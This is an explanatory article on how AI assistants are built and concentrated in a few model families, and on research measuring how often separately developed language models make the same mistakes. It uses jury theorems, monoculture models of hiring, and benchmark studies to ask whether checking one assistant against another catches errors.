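# Shared blind spots when societies rely on a few AI models for information

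## How a few AI models came to carry public information

A shared blind spot is a matter on which several artificial intelligence (AI) models fail in the same way. They may give the same false answer, lack the answer, or leave out the same relevant fact. This matters outside computer science because hundreds of millions of people now put everyday questions to assistants (chat products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude), and a handful of companies build the models behind them. Reference works have always contained mistakes, but an assistant's mistake may reach a very large public at once, and someone who checks one assistant against another may get the same mistake back.

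### From web text to an answer

An assistant is built around a language model, which is a statistical model of text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer breaks an enormous body of human writing into words and estimates how probable long sequences of them are. A model with good estimates can predict the next word of a text, and it produces a reply by predicting one word after another.

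A neural network does the estimating. It consists of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are the model's weights. When the network predicts badly, training shifts the weights so that the same prediction would be a little better next time. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

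The model learns facts from its training text; nobody enters them one by one. What it can reproduce about a drug's side effects or a small town's history depends on what and how much people had written about them by the time the developer gathered that text. Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

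Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use for answering questions. Developers then tune it by training it further on chosen examples and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on the preferences of people who rate the replies. Farrell and colleagues put the number of these raters in the tens of thousands. For mathematics and computer code, a program can check the answer instead. Few questions about history, politics or diet can be checked this way, so on those subjects raters may like replies that are not true.

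The last step turns the model into a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The company adds written instructions about how the model should respond and what it should decline, and it may add a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database after a question arrives and passes what it finds to the model. The model then writes its answer using both those documents and its training.

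Retrieval keeps answers current, but it also makes them depend on a search index, which another company may own. Microsoft announced in May 2023 that its Bing search engine would power web browsing in ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. So an assistant can go wrong for reasons unrelated to its weights, such as a false page in the index or an instruction to avoid a topic.

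### One model, many products

A model family is the set of models that one developer builds from a common line of training, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. An assistant is the product a person opens. There are far more assistants than families because a developer can sell access to its model to other companies, which can offer assistants built on it under their own names.

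OpenAI opened ChatGPT's technology to outside developers in March 2023, and Search Engine Journal lists Snapchat's My AI, the study aid Quizlet Q-Chat, the grocery service Instacart and Shopify's Shop among the first adopters. Microsoft had already added a chat feature using OpenAI's technology to Bing. A student who checked Q-Chat's answer in Bing's chat that spring would have consulted the same model family twice, probably without realising it. These companies may have changed suppliers since, but a count of brand names still overstates how many separate sources a person has.

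There are few model families largely because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training a state-of-the-art model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Development is also concentrated in two countries. Of the "notable" models that the research organisation Epoch counted for 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

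### How many people use them

OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late 2026, more than 100 million of them paying (RTTNews, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*, 2026). It had announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025 (IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). By Alphabet's count, Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026 (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

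Search may matter more than either app. Google places AI Overviews, short summaries written by its models, above the ordinary results for many queries, and it also offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports Google's figures of over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. People can read an Overview without having chosen to consult an AI. In July 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), spoke of one search experience across the two features in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. By October, the company was merging both with traditional search, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

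OpenAI says that ChatGPT now handles about 20% as many search-like queries as Google. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made the comparison, and cites an older outside estimate of about 12%, based on mid-2025 data.

These numbers deserve some suspicion because the companies count their own users. One counts by the week and the other by the month, and the same person can appear in every total, so the figures can't be added up into a market share. They do show that two companies each have AI products with roughly a billion users or more. Use is very uneven across the world. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption probably stayed below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If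 relying on a few models endangers what a society knows, some societies are much more exposed than others.

### Reach is not reliance

The user counts measure reach, the number of people who could see a given answer, but not reliance, the number who act on the answer or come to believe it without checking. For example, a billion people could see an error that only a few of them take seriously.

The best survey evidence is on news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveys people online each year for its *Digital News Report*, and the 2026 edition covered almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% the year before. Only 1% called AI their main source. Social media and video networks reached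 54%, television 52%, and news organisations' own sites and apps 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The Institute, quoted by GIJN, describes the trend as "fast rather than explosive growth", and Press Gazette notes that chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

So chatbots reach many more people than rely on them for news. Among the youngest respondents, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Chatbot users are also more likely to say they trust news from chatbots, at 44% compared with 17% of non-users.

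It is harder to establish whether people who get news from chatbots check it. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. This suggests that a little under half of these users say they check sources regularly, but the true share could be quite different because the percentages are small and rounded, and people tend to overstate habits like this. A third of those who use chatbots for news also ask them to judge how reliable a news source is, so even their checking depends on a chatbot.

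The 10% figure measures only part of the problem. It covers standalone chatbots but leaves out AI Overviews, which Google switches off for breaking news but shows for background questions about the same events. It also leaves out questions that are not about news. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's product lead told a journalist that over the past year people have moved from writing and coding help towards looking up people, places and products, and towards health and finance. If he is right, most of the reliance that matters may be on answers to ordinary factual questions, where a wrong dose or deadline can cause harm. He gave no figure for how many people act on those answers.

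### Earlier carriers of public knowledge

Nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. A source becomes information infrastructure when many other activities depend on it, people use it without inspecting it, and they could not quickly replace it. AI assistants already meet the first two conditions for many users. The third is less clear, since people can still use a search engine or a book.

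People relied on a few sources of information before AI models too. Most libraries held the same few encyclopedias, but each article read the same for everyone, and a critic could cite the page and ask for a correction in the next edition. News agencies sent the same dispatch to hundreds of papers, so any error in it spread just as widely. But the dispatch carried the agency's name, an editor read it before it was printed, and the agency could send a correction to the same papers. One company has dominated web search for two decades, but a results page shows documents by different authors, and readers can see them disagree.

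An assistant writes a new answer for each person, in private. Two people who ask the same question may get different wording, and critics have no fixed page to cite. When the developer fixes a fault, people who read the old answer do not hear about it. Assistants that link to their sources are more like search engines, provided readers follow the links.

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans place assistants in this history by arguing that people should regard large models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, that lets people use information others have accumulated. A library catalogue only points to that information, while a large model also reorganises it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language or thousands of old job applications into a new cover letter. They compare large models to market prices and government statistics, which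 compress a vast amount of detail into something usable but lose some of it.

Farrell and colleagues use the 2008 financial crisis as an example of what such a loss can do. Central banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. On those variables it looked stable, while instability built up in the housing market, to which the banks paid little attention. Farrell and colleagues add that societies developed institutions to temper earlier technologies. Print got editors, peer review and libel law, and markets got deposit insurance and securities regulators. These arrangements worked unevenly, and people had to fight for them.

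Farrell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that talk of agents misdescribes large models. Marchal and colleagues, at Google, take nearly the opposite view. They call language models "epistemic agents", systems that pursue knowledge goals on their own and shape what others come to know, and they leave open whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. Farrell and colleagues' objection to the word "agent" is weaker now that there are products like OpenAI's Dots, which, according to RTTNews, works through its own virtual computer and can monitor websites for a user. The disagreement matters less for shared blind spots than it may seem, because on either description human writing passes through a model before it reaches the reader. An agent moves the reader further from the original writing, since a person whose software monitors a website may never see the page.

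### The argument in four premises

The case that all this endangers a society's knowledge has four premises:

1. Many people rely on few model families.
2. Those families fail together.
3. People take over the failures.
4. Other institutions do not catch them.

If all four hold, a society can be wrong about something, or ignorant of it, in a way that it cannot easily notice.

Bengio and colleagues list reliance on a small number of models among the institutional challenges of AI. They say it creates "single points of failure", because a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. They add that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities. Their concern is mostly with faults in software and services, which are often obvious. In March 2023, for example, an outage cut off all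 of ChatGPT's users for several hours, and anyone who tried to use it would have noticed. A false answer that every model family gives is harder to notice because it doesn't interrupt the service.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If the model families err independently, a second assistant will often expose the first one's mistake, however many people use both. If they err together but readers treat the answers as hearsay, readers won't come to believe the errors. And if teachers, doctors, editors and courts keep working from sources other than the same models, they can correct a false belief that millions got from a chatbot.

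## Why shared errors are harder to catch than independent ones

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer can put the question to another assistant. Whether this helps depends on how the two fail.

### Error, gap and omission

Suppose a traveller asks three assistants, each built on a different model family, whether a small town's museum is open on Mondays. It began closing on Mondays last spring, but nearly every web page still gives the old hours, and all three assistants say it is open. This is a shared error, in which several models give the same wrong answer.

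Then she asks what year the town's bridge opened. Hardly anyone has written about the bridge, and the assistants answer 1931, 1948 and 1956. This is a shared gap, in which several models lack the answer and guess differently.

Finally, she asks which documents she needs to enter the country. Each assistant correctly lists a passport and a visa, but none mentions that border officers turn away travelers whose passports expire within six months. This is a shared omission, in which several models leave out the same true and relevant claim, though nothing they say is false.

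Comparing the assistants exposes only the gap, where they give three different years. The years cannot all be right, so the traveller knows to look elsewhere. The assistants agree about the museum, and their agreement looks like confirmation. The omission is even harder to find, because she could check every sentence against an official source and find each one true.

Comparing models' answers to yes-or-no questions can miss even gaps in their knowledge. Three models that guess at random will all give the same answer a quarter of the time, so questions with many possible answers are better for finding gaps. If a model says it does not know, the gap is clear without any comparison.

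Inaccuracy, hallucination and bias are all different from shared error. Inaccuracy is how often one source is wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time may err on different questions or on the same ones, and their accuracy scores would not show which. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, and a single model can produce one. At least two of the three years the models gave for the bridge are hallucinations, as comparing the answers reveals. If all three models had invented the same year, that would be a shared error. The museum's hours are arguably not a hallucination, since the models repeated what people had written. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, such as describing one political party more kindly than another. Models that lean the same way will tend to share errors and omissions, though unbiased models can share errors too.

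### What agreement is worth

Suppose three sources answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one source being wrong doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong, the chance that all three are wrong about a question is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. For three copies of a single source, the chance is 20%, because whenever one copy is wrong they all are.

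The independent sources agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree they are right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48% they disagree, which alerts the reader to a possible error. The copies always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the second and third copies add no information, though consulting them may well make a reader feel surer.

Most real sources fall somewhere between these extremes. Error correlation, written r, describes where: it is 0 for independent errors and 1 for copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study of panels of AI models that grade other models' work, uses a formula from survey statistics to turn r into an effective number of sources:

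effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When a person averages the answers of n independent sources, the variance of the error is 1/n that of a single source. If the sources' errors have correlation r, that variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger, so the n sources are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five sources count as about 2.8 at r = 0.2 and about 1.2 at r = 0.8. Adding sources helps less and less, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 at r = 0.2 and 1.25 at r = 0.8. By this measure, Kohli's nine models, from seven families, count as about two.

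The formula assumes that every source's errors have the same variance, which for yes-or-no questions means that all sources are wrong equally often. It also assumes that every pair of sources has the same correlation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) offers a way to picture equal correlation, in which each model's tendency to err on a question combines one hidden factor common to all the models with some noise of its own. Correlations between real models may be unequal, since two models from one developer might resemble each other more than they resemble a third.

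A more serious limit is that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*). Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time, and r is 0.2 for every pair. If two sources often err together but all three never do, the majority is wrong on 21.6% of questions, which is worse than using one source alone, but comparing the sources exposes every mistake because at least one always dissents. With the same accuracy and r, if each mistake instead belongs either to one source or to all three, the majority is wrong on only 7.2% of questions, but comparison exposes none of those errors because all three sources agree. Anyone who wants to know whether a second or third assistant will catch mistakes therefore needs to know which mistakes coincide, as well as the average r.

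### Condorcet's theorem and the common record

The hope that many sources will correct each other has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, better than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five, and 99.3% in a group of thirteen.

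The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can be correlated even when voters do not influence each other, because the votes can have common causes. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witness, and if the witness lies convincingly, most of them will make the same error. Similarly, AI models from developers who share no code can still learn a museum's old opening hours from the same pages.

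A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows voters' judgments to have common causes. It assumes that voters judge independently given the evidence they share, and that this evidence helps them more often than it misleads them. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%, which is roughly the share of questions on which the shared evidence points towards the truth.

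Suppose the written record behind the 80% sources is sound on nine questions in ten, and each source is right 87.5% of the time on those. On the remaining tenth, the record is misleading and each source is right only 12.5% of the time. Each source is still right 80% of the time overall. But three of them are unanimously wrong on 6.9% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent, and when they all agree they are right about 90% of the time instead of 98.5%. Consulting more such sources can never make the majority right on more than 90% of questions, and it makes a wrong majority more likely on the questions where the record is misleading.

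### When people see each other's answers

People who start out judging independently can lose that independence when they influence one another. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve. The students estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate close to the truth, so nobody gained by conforming. Between rounds, the students in each group saw the group's average estimate on two questions, every member's estimates on another two, and no information about the others' answers on the last two, which served as the control.

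On the questions where students in groups of twelve saw others' estimates, their answers became much more similar, but the error of the group's collective estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the range of answers, so someone consulting the group would have had a worse idea of where it was. Yet the students' confidence in their answers rose compared with the control questions.

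However, the individuals' estimates did improve on average. For squared errors, the average individual error equals the collective error plus the diversity of the estimates, so if diversity falls and the collective error doesn't change, the average individual error must fall too. The same exchange of information can therefore make individuals slightly more accurate on average while making the group less useful to anyone who relies on it for independent opinions.

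The crowd in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was "wise" only by a suitable average. The ordinary mean of the first estimates beat individual guesses in just 21.3% of cases, because a few enormous guesses pulled it upwards, while an average on a logarithmic scale did so in 77.1%. Social influence also did less harm on easier questions. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of influence depends on how centralised the network is in combination with how the initial estimates are distributed. The network's structure alone therefore doesn't determine whether influence helps or harms. An AI assistant that answers everyone is a very centralised influence, but the participants in these experiments did not consult one.

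### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), offers an explanation of why people would give up independent sources even if independence is valuable. The model concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that behave alike. They show that monoculture can do harm without any unexpected shock, whereas the usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one such shock may ruin every field at once.

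In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which neither firm can see. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. If both firms do their own ranking, their mistakes are independent, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same list. A randomly chosen firm hires the top candidate on its list, and then the other firm hires the top remaining candidate on its own list.

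This example uses the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, to rank three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, which is 2.0 for a firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm's. The firm's ranking therefore puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

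| | Firm B ranks for itself | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A ranks for itself** | A 6.21, B 6.21 | A 6.14, B 6.41 |
| **Firm A uses the algorithm** | A 6.41, B 6.14 | A 6.19, B 6.19 |

Firm A does better with the algorithm whether firm B ranks for itself (6.41 against 6.21) or also uses the algorithm (6.19 against 6.14). The same holds for B, so both adopt it, and each gets 6.19 instead of the 6.21 it would have got if neither had adopted it.

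The loss comes from the second firm's hire. With the algorithm, the first hire improves from 7.14 to 7.39 on average, but the second drops from 5.27 to 5.00 because the second firm has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. With a separate ranking, a good candidate whom the algorithm had placed last would have had another chance.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking is still better on average than the one below. Second, the firm that hires second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose even though it leaves the two worse off in total.

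The theorem establishes only that such an algorithm exists, not that shared algorithms usually do harm. In the example, the loss is about 0.2%, and it disappears if the algorithm is slightly better. With a factor of 2.3, both firms get 6.25. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also show that monoculture has no effect under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces, total value can go from positive to negative.

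### The reply from the applicants' side

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure what firms gain. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) also study what happens to applicants. Their market has many firms, many applicants and fewer jobs than applicants, who choose among their offers based on their own preferences.

Their result is worse for firms than the two-firm result. When each firm judges independently, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm rates them highly enough. If there are many firms and noise rarely produces extreme scores, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even though each firm judges poorly. Firms that share an algorithm lose this benefit, and adding more firms does not restore it.

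But applicants are better off on average under monoculture. If an applicant's score is high enough for one firm, it is high enough for all of them, so the applicant can take the job they like best. With independent judgements, many have to settle for whichever firm happened to rate them highly. In Peng and Garg's model, a single algorithm can't shut more people out of work, because firms fill the same number of jobs either way. It does change who goes without a job, and some strong applicants become more likely to be among them. Peng and Garg note that their results do not address whether monoculture spreads racial or socioeconomic bias.

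That fixed number of jobs matters a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which found that models often agree when both are wrong, also simulated an earlier stage of hiring, where the number of people who get through is not fixed. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, so several firms could interview the same person. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% under purely random rankings. Some of the difference is legitimate, since competent judges should agree that certain people do not fit a job, but the comparison shows that exclusion can grow when the number of places is not fixed.

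How much total harm monoculture does is still disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare lost in a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves other models of monoculture for future work.

### What carries over to information

The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model arises because a job goes to only one person, whereas any number of people can use the same fact. If a thousand people each want to know a drug's dose, those who ask first don't leave the others with a worse answer. The paradox therefore does not arise when each person asks one source and acts alone, and a more accurate common source means fewer wrong beliefs.

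Peng and Garg's reassuring result about job applicants does not carry over to information either. Applicants do well on average because the same number of jobs gets filled, whatever the algorithm gets wrong. The number of true beliefs is not fixed, so a common source can be wrong about a dose for everyone who asks without anyone else gaining a correct belief.

The models fit better where an assistant recommends things, since a short answer has room for only a few restaurants, books or scientific papers. A good paper that every assistant leaves out is like a strong applicant whom every firm rejects. Independent judges would have given it more chances. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend their argument from job candidates to overlooked songs and entrepreneurs.

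Their account of incentives also applies here, and it matters more for knowledge than the small numerical losses do. A person who switches to the most accurate source benefits, but part of the harm falls on other people, who lose someone able to contradict them, and no one is likely to notice. This matters when a group depends on combining separate judgements, as forecasters, juries and scientists do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) argues that if many forecasters consult a few models that make similar errors, their opinions may contain much less independent information than their number suggests. In forecasting, three leading models had an average error correlation of 0.77.

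### One excellent source or ten mediocre ones

Diversity of sources is hardest to defend when one shared source is much more accurate than the alternatives. Suppose one source answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while ten independent sources each answer 80% correctly.

A person who consults only one source does best with the excellent one, which misleads her on one question in a hundred, while each of the others misleads her on one in five. Polling all ten of the others is still less accurate than using the excellent source alone. Their majority is right on 96.7% of questions and wrong on 0.6%, and they split evenly on the other 2.6%. If she breaks ties with a coin, she is right about 98% of the time, after ten times the work. She would need thirteen such sources to beat 99%, and they would have to be independent. If they all depended on the misleading record described above, no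 number of them would pass 90%.

A single source is better than several when people act separately on what they learn and something outside the source soon exposes its mistakes. For example, a traveller given the wrong train time misses the train and complains, and somebody corrects the timetable. A single source is also better when the only alternatives are mediocre sources that all make the same mistakes.

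The single source gets 100 of 10,000 questions wrong, and everyone who asks one of those questions gets the same wrong answer. If the public were spread across the ten weaker sources, individuals would hold far more false beliefs, but about eight of the ten sources would be right on a typical question, and people who were wrong could meet people who were right. All ten would be wrong together on only about one question in ten million. That protection against shared error could outweigh some loss of everyday accuracy if a false belief takes years to show its effects, or does most damage when everybody holds it. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on the harm, which these figures don't measure.

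The 99% figure is also an average, and it covers only questions that somebody has checked. The remaining mistakes may cluster in one subject, such as the law of a small country, where the source could be wrong most of the time without much effect on its overall score. The source may also get worse after an update. With no other source in use, people would have to discover either problem by checking documents or observing the world directly.

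The weaker sources would be useful for catching the excellent source's errors. Suppose that people rely on the excellent source but keep the other ten running as a check, and that its errors are independent of theirs. The majority of the ten would contradict it on about 1.6% of questions. The excellent source would be wrong in around 60% of those conflicts, and investigating those conflicts would uncover nearly 97% of its mistakes. The ten can serve as a check only while someone keeps them running, and nobody has much reason to do so when readers each sensibly choose the better source.

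## Whether separately built models make the same mistakes

That comparison assumed the ten weaker sources were independent. Companies build their models separately, and someone who checks ChatGPT's answer in Gemini relies on the two making different mistakes. Researchers can test whether models do by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### How often two wrong models agree

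Kim and colleagues made the largest such comparison, using models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, which two public leaderboards had already collected. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had results for 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each.

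If two models both get a four-option question wrong and each picks a wrong option at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

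These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so two good models don't look alike merely because they are both right. On HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed. Their wrong answers differed on the other 40%, which would have alerted anyone who asked both.

More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average (more accurate than roughly five models in six), Kim and colleagues' regression gives about 74%. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, however, having the same developer added about 7 points, the same underlying architecture about 8, and higher accuracy in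 both models about 5.

Some pairs of models from different companies almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

### What the measures leave out

A matching rate among joint mistakes doesn't reveal how many joint mistakes there are. Two models could nearly always err on different questions and still match every time they happened to err together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that takes account of both:

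CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or 65.3%. If they give the same answer 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. When a model's probabilities for each option are available, Goel and colleagues use those instead of its single answer, so a model that splits 51 to 49 between two options counts as close to one that splits 49 to 51.

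Plain error correlation, the r in the formula for the effective number of sources, also doesn't measure whether two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. The table compares the measures for three imaginary pairs of models, where each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly.

| Pair | Error correlation | Same answer when both are wrong | CAPA | First model's mistakes that the second exposes |
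|---|---|---|---|---|
| Err on unrelated questions, but always choose the same wrong option when both err | 0 | 100% | 0.08 | 80% |
| Err on the same questions, but never choose the same wrong option | 1 | 0% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Copies of one model | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |

Someone using a second assistant as a check needs the information in the last column, which none of the three measures gives directly. Two models can have a high error correlation even when comparing their answers would expose every mistake, as in the second row, because they may fail on the same questions but give different wrong answers.

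Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam whose questions have up to ten options, and on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding with a different measure, but the evidence is not fully independent because both teams used the same leaderboard.

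### Tempting options and faulty questions

Both teams assume that chance would spread wrong answers evenly across the wrong options, but exam writers design wrong options to tempt people. Suppose 75% of people who get a question wrong choose one tempting option, 15% choose another and 10% choose the last. Two people who independently get the question wrong will then choose the same option about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.1²), which matches the average rate for models on HELM. Neither team tested people on the questions, so their results don't establish that two models make the same mistakes more often than two students would.

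This objection matters less to someone checking an answer. If a second assistant repeats the first one's mistake, the check fails whether the cause is shared training or a question that misleads both. But the cause does affect what would help. If the question also misleads people, asking a person instead of another model would help less than the 60% figure suggests.

Question difficulty might partly explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Good models fail mostly on harder questions, which may have the most tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and may attract better models. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend.

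*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline. Each model answers every question five times, and the baseline for a pair depends on how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match. A tempting wrong option therefore raises both the baseline and the rate at which the pair's wrong answers match. This method can show that two models are more alike than models usually are, but not how alike models are in general, because a mistake that every model makes becomes part of the baseline.

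Some apparent shared mistakes are errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) analysed 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of those seven questions were faulty, because the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Seven questions are too few to account for the overall pattern. The typical pair of models in Bradley's data had about 4,600 mistakes in common, so even the full 160 make up less than 4% of them, and he considers the official answer correct on most of the 160. But the 160 make up 16% of the mistakes for the pair with the fewest in common, which had 994. As models improve, they get more of the sound questions right but are still marked wrong on the faulty ones, so bad answer keys could produce some of the rise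 in similarity as accuracy increases.

Models can also favour an option for reasons that have little to do with the question. Bradley took nine questions about short passages, withheld the passages, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the question and left only the options, it still chose some options much more often than others. Models may therefore agree on a wrong option partly because of how the options read, and this effect would not carry over to a conversation without options.

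A simpler preference, such as for the letter A over C, seems to explain less. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference among answer letters, but it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

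Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues published *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a test of 15 models without internet access, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on 305 four-option questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which Manrique and colleagues interpret as a sign of shared misconceptions.

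That figure may not measure the same thing as HELM's 60%, although it looks far worse. Manrique and colleagues don't give a formula or the level expected by chance. If they took the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models guessing at random among the wrong options would average 67%. If seven of eight failing models chose the same option, the share would be 87.5%, but only 75% of the pairs of failing models would match.

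They also had the 15 models vote. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, and they attribute the difference to correlated errors. But a majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter even when errors are independent. For example, if three independent voters are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right 82% of the time.

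If these 15 models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, a majority of them would have been right about 98% of the time. The gap between that and the actual 84% suggests that their errors were dependent. The majority scoring below Gemini is not evidence of this.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at each four-option question would do about as well. The chance that all 15 guesses are wrong is 0.75 to the power of 15, or 1.3%, so at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't by itself show, as Manrique and colleagues say, that the collective "knows" the answer and voting fails to recover it.

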